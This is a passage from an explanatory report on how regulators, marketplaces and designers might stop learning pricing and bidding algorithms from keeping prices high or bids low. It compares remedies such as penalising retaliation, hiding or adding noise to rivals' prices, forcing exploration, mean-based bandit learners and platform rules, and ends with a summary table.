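Many of the technical remedies that researchers have proposed for high prices are meant to stop pricing programs from punishing rivals that cut prices, on the assumption that a learned threat of punishment keeps prices high. These remedies do little when sellers never learned such a threat, and some withhold information that a seller stuck on a mistaken price would need to correct it. Remedies that change how programs learn work better against errors but can leave programs able to collude by strategy.

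### Training programs not to retaliate

Sivachandran and Paleja designed a training method called CURB, described in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, that makes retaliation costly for a program while it learns. It has four steps:

1. **Flag price cuts.** A rival's price counts as a cut if it is below the median of that rival's last 500 prices.
2. **Measure the reaction.** CURB compares the prices a program charges after a cut with those it charges at other times. The measure is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.
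3. **Penalise the reaction.** CURB multiplies this measure by a penalty strength and subtracts the result from the profit that the program learns from.
4. **Inject experiences.** Every 100 periods, the program receives five invented records in which it undercuts its rival, nobody retaliates, and it earns what the demand formula predicts.

Suppose a seller with two possible prices charges the low one in 70 per cent of periods after a cut and in 10 per cent of other periods. The measure is then 0.6, so at a penalty strength of 0.2 the seller loses 0.12 per period, on a scale where a cartel member earns 1.

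In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, Δ fell from 0.88 without CURB to 0.003 with CURB at a penalty strength of 0.2. CURB also worked with three sellers, though only a stronger penalty brought Δ close to zero. Its invented experiences alone hardly changed the outcome, and its penalty alone lowered profits only partly.

The penalty can turn strategic collusion into a shared error. After training with a penalty but no invented experiences, a program no longer reacted when the researchers forced its rival to cut its price. Retaliation had stopped, but full competition had not returned. Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that their proof rules out threats but not high prices, because two programs that ignore each other could both charge the monopoly price permanently.

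The penalty would also have no effect on programs that were stuck from the start. Two sellers without memory cannot react to a rival's last price, so their measure is 0 and they incur no penalty. The same should hold for the over-pruning speculators, because they ignored a forced deviation.

The invented experiences are more promising against errors, because a stuck seller really could undercut without being punished, as the invented records show. For a program facing a real threat, such records are false until the penalty has removed the threat. In the payoff table, with α = 0.1, seven such records would raise a stuck seller's estimate for the low price from 1 to above 2, and the seller would start to undercut. At CURB's rate, this would take 200 periods. Nobody has tested this, and whoever invents the records would first have to know what undercutting earns, which a stuck seller doesn't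 know. In the simulations, the researchers could take the figure from their own demand formula.

### Hiding rivals' prices

Another approach is to restrict what sellers can observe, since a program cannot punish a price cut it doesn't detect. Conjeaud and colleagues tested this with Q-learners that had memory and changed their prices at different times. Programs that observed their rival's current price kept profits high and punished price cuts. Programs that observed only the rival's average price since their own last change earned barely more than programs that chose prices at random, and showed hardly any sign of punishment. When all programs changed prices simultaneously, they colluded with either type of information.

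The researchers suggest that online marketplaces publish prices averaged over time instead of current prices, and that regulators limit the automated collection of prices from competitors' websites. Customers could still see current prices.

Public policy has sometimes done the opposite. Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, so that drivers can compare them. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, most academic studies find that prices rose and that stations colluded tacitly. Germany also publishes petrol prices but lets stations change them at any time, and publication increased competition there. The two markets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But programs also need simultaneous changes to fall into lockstep, so a rule like FuelWatch's could encourage both strategic threats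 and learning errors.

Hiding competitors' prices from sellers can't help if the sellers never used them. It could even harm customers when sellers fit a demand line to their sales. In the earlier two-seller example, sellers that include each other's prices in the fit end up at the competitive price of 1.5625. If a regulator hides those prices, the sellers may instead settle at 1.79 or even at the cartel price of 2.083, depending on how closely their prices have moved together.

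### Adding noise to market data

A milder restriction is to make the data less accurate. *Too Noisy to Collude?* (Zhang, 2025) proposes that regulators require random errors in the pooled market data that shared pricing software uses. In the model, two firms each know their own demand, receive a noisy estimate of the other's, and calculate a price. They then take the higher price as their target, and each closes a fixed share of the gap every round. Noise pushes their starting prices further apart, so they take longer to agree.

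But the delay is small. If the firms close 10 per cent of the gap in each round, Zhang's formula implies that doubling the noise adds only about seven rounds, or seven hours if their software changes prices hourly. Firms that can request the data repeatedly can also average out much of the noise.

Noise can even raise the target. Without noise, both firms in the two-seller example would start at 1.5625, so their target would be the competitive price. With noise, one firm usually overestimates its rival's demand and sets a higher price, which becomes the target. If the noise has a scale of 0.5 and the true baseline demand is 2.5, the average target is 1.60. Zhang describes the proposal as a heuristic rather than a finished policy, and shows that too much noise harms honest firms and their customers.

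There is better evidence that noise weakens threats learned by trial and error, as it did in the simulated trading market. Sivachandran and Paleja gave Q-learners only an imperfect view of each other's choices in a market where firms choose quantities. Collusion decreased but did not disappear.

The model does not include programs that learn from their own results. For those programs, the effect of noise depends on what becomes noisy. Random orders in a financial market make profits noisier, which strengthens over-pruning. In retail markets, noisier profits can help because they break up lockstep. Rivals' prices can also be made noisy. In an article for ProMarket, Zhang gives the example of software that receives a figure of 5.20 or 4.80 when a competitor charges 5. A seller that includes such figures in its demand estimate corrects only part of its error. If the noise varies as much as the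 part of the rival's price that moves independently of the seller's own, half of the error remains. Where hiding prices would raise them from 1.5625 to 1.79, this much noise would raise them to 1.67.

### Who pays for exploration

More random exploration addresses the learning error directly. It lowered prices in several of the earlier experiments, as long as sellers explored independently and did not stop too soon. However, someone has to bear the financial cost of that exploration.

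Carissimo and colleagues point out that exploration is free if only a program's final performance matters, but costly if its owner also cares about the profits earned while it learns. A vendor that trains software in a simulator can therefore explore for free, while a shop that experiments on its customers gives up profit. But training in a simulator can only correct the program's errors about the simulated rivals and customers that the designer included.

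Customers may also pay more if the programs explore too much. In simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, increasing exploration first reduced the profits of memoryless programs, then raised them. At high exploration rates, the programs no longer learned to keep prices high, but they often charged high prices by chance. The competitive price was about 1.47, while a price drawn at random from the available range averaged about 1.70.

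In the payoff table, an owner who foresees that a rival will follow a price cut has little reason to explore. A regulator could require exploration, and in this example one exploring seller would be enough. But the regulator should not give all sellers the same test days, because simultaneous experiments can create the error that exploration is meant to correct.

Exploration is less dependable against collusion enforced by threats. Q-learners that kept exploring at a constant rate could still sustain a strategy of punishing and forgiving. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the harm depends on how well a collusive strategy withstands continual noise, as well as on whether one exists.

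### What a bidder can learn from bids it did not make

A program loses less by exploring if it can learn about an action without taking it. One example is the auctions in which websites sell advertising space. Each takes a fraction of a second, and advertisers use software to bid in thousands of them a day. Here the harmful outcome is low bids rather than high prices, and the website loses money.

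Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders that valued every item at 1 and chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. The winner paid its own bid in first-price auctions and the loser's bid in second-price auctions. In both formats, the competitive benchmark is for each bidder to offer 0.95. The bidders were Q-learners without memory that started with optimistic estimates and explored a little at random, less so over time. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, final revenue averaged 0.95 per item in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions.

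Suppose both programs bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one of them tries 0.35, it wins every auction and earns 0.65, so it keeps the new bid. The other now earns nothing and looks for a better bid. If it also settles on 0.35, each earns only 0.325. The programs lower their estimates for 0.35, but because they no longer bid 0.30, they do not learn that it would now lose every auction. Eventually both return to 0.30 or another low bid.

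In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid does not affect what it pays. Against a rival that bids 0.30, a program earns 0.70 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no incentive to keep its bid close to its rival's. The next time the two bids match, they tend to be higher than before. Once both programs bid 0.95, if one lowers its bid, the other has no reason to follow. In a first-price auction, the other program does have a reason to lower its bid, because it can save money by bidding just one step above its rival.

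Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations:

- In a second-price auction, bidding close to full value is best whatever the rival does, which might make it easier to learn. But the programs also bid competitively when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids weighted heavily towards the lower one, although no bid is always best under that rule.
- In a first-price auction, fewer of the higher bids are profitable, so the programs might have overlooked them. But the results hardly changed when the programs could try only the bids next to their current one.
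- The programs might never have discovered low bids in second-price auctions. But when the researchers started both programs at 0.40 and let them explore enough, they returned to competitive bids in second-price auctions and kept bidding low in first-price ones.

An artificial push towards lower bids produced low bids in both kinds of auction, which supports the explanation that winning by as little as possible keeps first-price bids low.

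The remedy is to tell each bidder, after every auction, the lowest bid that would have won. The program can then work out what every bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. Against a rival that bids 0.35, it calculates that a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing, 0.35 would have earned 0.325, and 0.40 would have earned 0.60. The outdated estimate for 0.30 falls, and the program raises its bid. When both programs bid the same amount, either can profit by bidding one step higher, until both reach 0.90. At that point, sharing the auctions earns 0.05, the same as winning them all at 0.95. In 500 simulations with this information, the programs bid close to the competitive level and tended to stop at 0.90.

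Google introduced such a message in 2019, when it changed its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz see this as support for their result, but Google's decision to introduce the message is not evidence of what happened to bids.

The gap between the two formats may be larger or smaller with other software. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depend on the programs' starting estimates. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found almost no difference between the formats among its Q-learners, although second-price auctions raised more revenue when bidders used more advanced bandit algorithms. The case for informing bidders is stronger, because updating all estimates at once also restored competition among pricing programs.

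Updating on untried actions helps only if the program draws the right conclusions about them. Sellers that estimate demand without accounting for rivals' prices already update on every price, and they need a better model instead. Both examples support Hartline and colleagues' view that the law should not ban all information exchange among learning algorithms.

### Choosing a learning rule that finds the competitive price

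A program that cannot get more information may still be able to make better use of its own results. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, by Bichler and colleagues, studies "mean-based" algorithms, which compare what each price would have earned on average over all past periods and almost never choose a price whose average is clearly lower than another's.

Suppose two sellers in the payoff table have both charged the high price in 90 periods and the low price in ten. A program that averages only what it earned values the high price at 2 and the low price at 1. But against the rival's prices over all 100 periods, the high price would have earned 1.8 on average and the low price 2.8. A mean-based program therefore chooses the low price, even though its rival has always charged the same price as it did.

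The program can do this without seeing its rival's prices. Exp3, the bandit algorithm that den Boer and colleagues tested against Q-learning, has mean-based versions. It chooses each price with a known probability and divides the profit it earns by that probability, as the regret audit does with sales. Because it chooses independently of its rival, its estimates of each price's profit are right on average.

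Bichler and colleagues prove that if all sellers use mean-based algorithms, they eventually use only prices that are a best response to something their rivals might still charge. In the two-seller example, the best response to any price between 0 and 2.5 lies between 1.25 and 1.75. Once both sellers stay within that range, the best responses lie between 1.50 and 1.60, then between 1.55 and 1.57, and so on until only 1.5625 remains. If the sellers can choose only from a limited set of prices, they may end up one step away from that price. The proof covers this kind of demand and markets where the cheapest seller serves everyone. It also allows for noisy profits and for sellers that enter at different times.

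The guarantee is weaker in practice because the mean-based version of Exp3 explores for so long that the researchers consider it impractical. Most of their experiments used a faster version that the proof does not cover. The faster version still priced competitively after 250,000 periods, as did two other common bandit algorithms. Only the upper confidence bound algorithm kept prices high, and only when every seller used it. Its prices were much lower with more than three sellers. But customers also buy while the programs are learning, and in den Boer and colleagues' test, two Exp3 programs earned a Δ of 0.37 counting all profits from the start.

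The guarantee also requires every seller to use a suitable algorithm. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, the seller described earlier that draws high prices at random keeps prices high even against a sound learner. Such cases make it hard to write a list of forbidden algorithms. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the paper, told Quanta Magazine that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out". The audit proposed by Hartline and colleagues needs no such list, because it tests a seller's results and good algorithms can pass it.

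### Changing the marketplace

An online marketplace can make undercutting more attractive without changing the sellers' software. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that show customers only some sellers and favour those that cut their prices. In theory, such rules can greatly help customers even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In simulations with Q-learners, customers sometimes benefited only when the rules depended on past prices and treated sellers unequally, which stopped the programs from sharing profits by taking turns serving customers.

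Sivachandran and Paleja trained programs under each kind of rule, then removed the rule and measured their prices. Δ was 0.07 after training under the simple rule and 0.04 after training under the rule that uses past prices. But after the simple rule, one seller charged 1.45 on average and the other 1.72, so some customers still paid well above the competitive price of 1.47. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), the marketplace itself learns which sellers to display.

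Such rules could also end a learning error sooner, but only if the programs still explore, because a seller that never tries the low price never receives the larger reward. Suppose extra customers raise a lone undercutter's payoff in the table from 3 to 5. With α = 0.1, a stuck seller would then need three tries instead of seven to learn that the low price is better.

Adding competitors helps against most of the causes. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions, three bidders found it harder than two to keep bids low, though very patient bidders still managed it. Adding a bidder that bid at random pushed the others' bids up to about 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that would have been best for them. But Baek and colleagues found that adding sellers does not prevent the error that sellers make when they leave rivals out of their demand estimates.

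Varied software helps if the programs learn differently. Bichler and colleagues found that pairs of different bandit algorithms nearly always priced competitively, and *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* found that Q-learners bid much more against Exp3 than against each other. Varying only the settings of one algorithm is less reliable, as Douglas and colleagues found with upper confidence bound programs.

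### When curing an error makes room for a strategy

Information that corrects an error can also make it possible to threaten punishment. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that if bidders learn the lowest bid that would have won, they might switch to software that remembers it. Two such programs could both bid 0.05 and return to 0.95 permanently if either bids more. With the 19 bids in the simulations, this threat would deter any bidder with a discount factor above about 0.49, and the simulated bidders' discount factor was 0.99. Similarly, sellers that track rivals' prices to estimate demand correctly can use those prices to detect and punish price cuts.

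Removing the cause of an error may therefore leave prices unchanged. In the simulated trading market, over-pruning and threats produced similar profits, so a regulator that reduced the noise would have replaced over-pruning with threats. Combining remedies is safer, as CURB does by penalising retaliation and teaching programs that undercutting is profitable.

In the table, "tested" means an experiment or a proof covers the case, at least in a simplified market. "Inferred" means the answer follows only from how the mechanism works.

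| Remedy | Learned threat | Over-pruning | Lockstep | Rivals' prices left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise retaliation | Ends retaliation, lowers profits partly (tested) | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) |
| Inject experiences of unpunished undercutting | Works only with the penalty (tested) | Helps (inferred) | Helps (inferred) | Helps if the seller's estimate uses them (inferred) |
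| Hide rivals' current prices | Helps if price changes are staggered (tested) | No effect (inferred) | No effect (tested) | Makes it worse (tested) |
| Add noise | Helps (tested) | Makes it worse (tested) | Often helps (tested) | Noisy profits help (tested), noisy rival prices harm (inferred) |
| Explore more, independently | Some threats survive (tested) | Helps (tested in simpler learners) | Helps (tested) | Helps if it continues (tested) |
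| Update on actions not taken | Threats may survive (inferred) | Helps (inferred) | Ends it (tested) | No effect unless the model includes rivals (inferred) |
| Include rivals' prices in demand estimates | May make threats easier (inferred) | No effect (inferred) | Little effect without exploration (inferred) | Ends it (tested) |
| Use mean-based algorithms | No threat without memory (inferred) | Ends it eventually (tested) | Ends it eventually (tested) | Ends it eventually (tested) |
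| Stagger price changes | Helps if current prices are hidden (tested) | No effect (inferred) | Helps (tested) | Helps (inferred) |
| Favour sellers that cut prices | Helps (tested) | Helps if programs explore (inferred) | Helps if programs explore (inferred) | Unclear |
| Add competitors | Helps (tested) | Helps (tested) | Helps (tested) | Little effect (tested) |
| Vary the software | Unclear | Helps a little (tested) | Usually helps (tested) | Helps if sellers experiment very differently (tested) |
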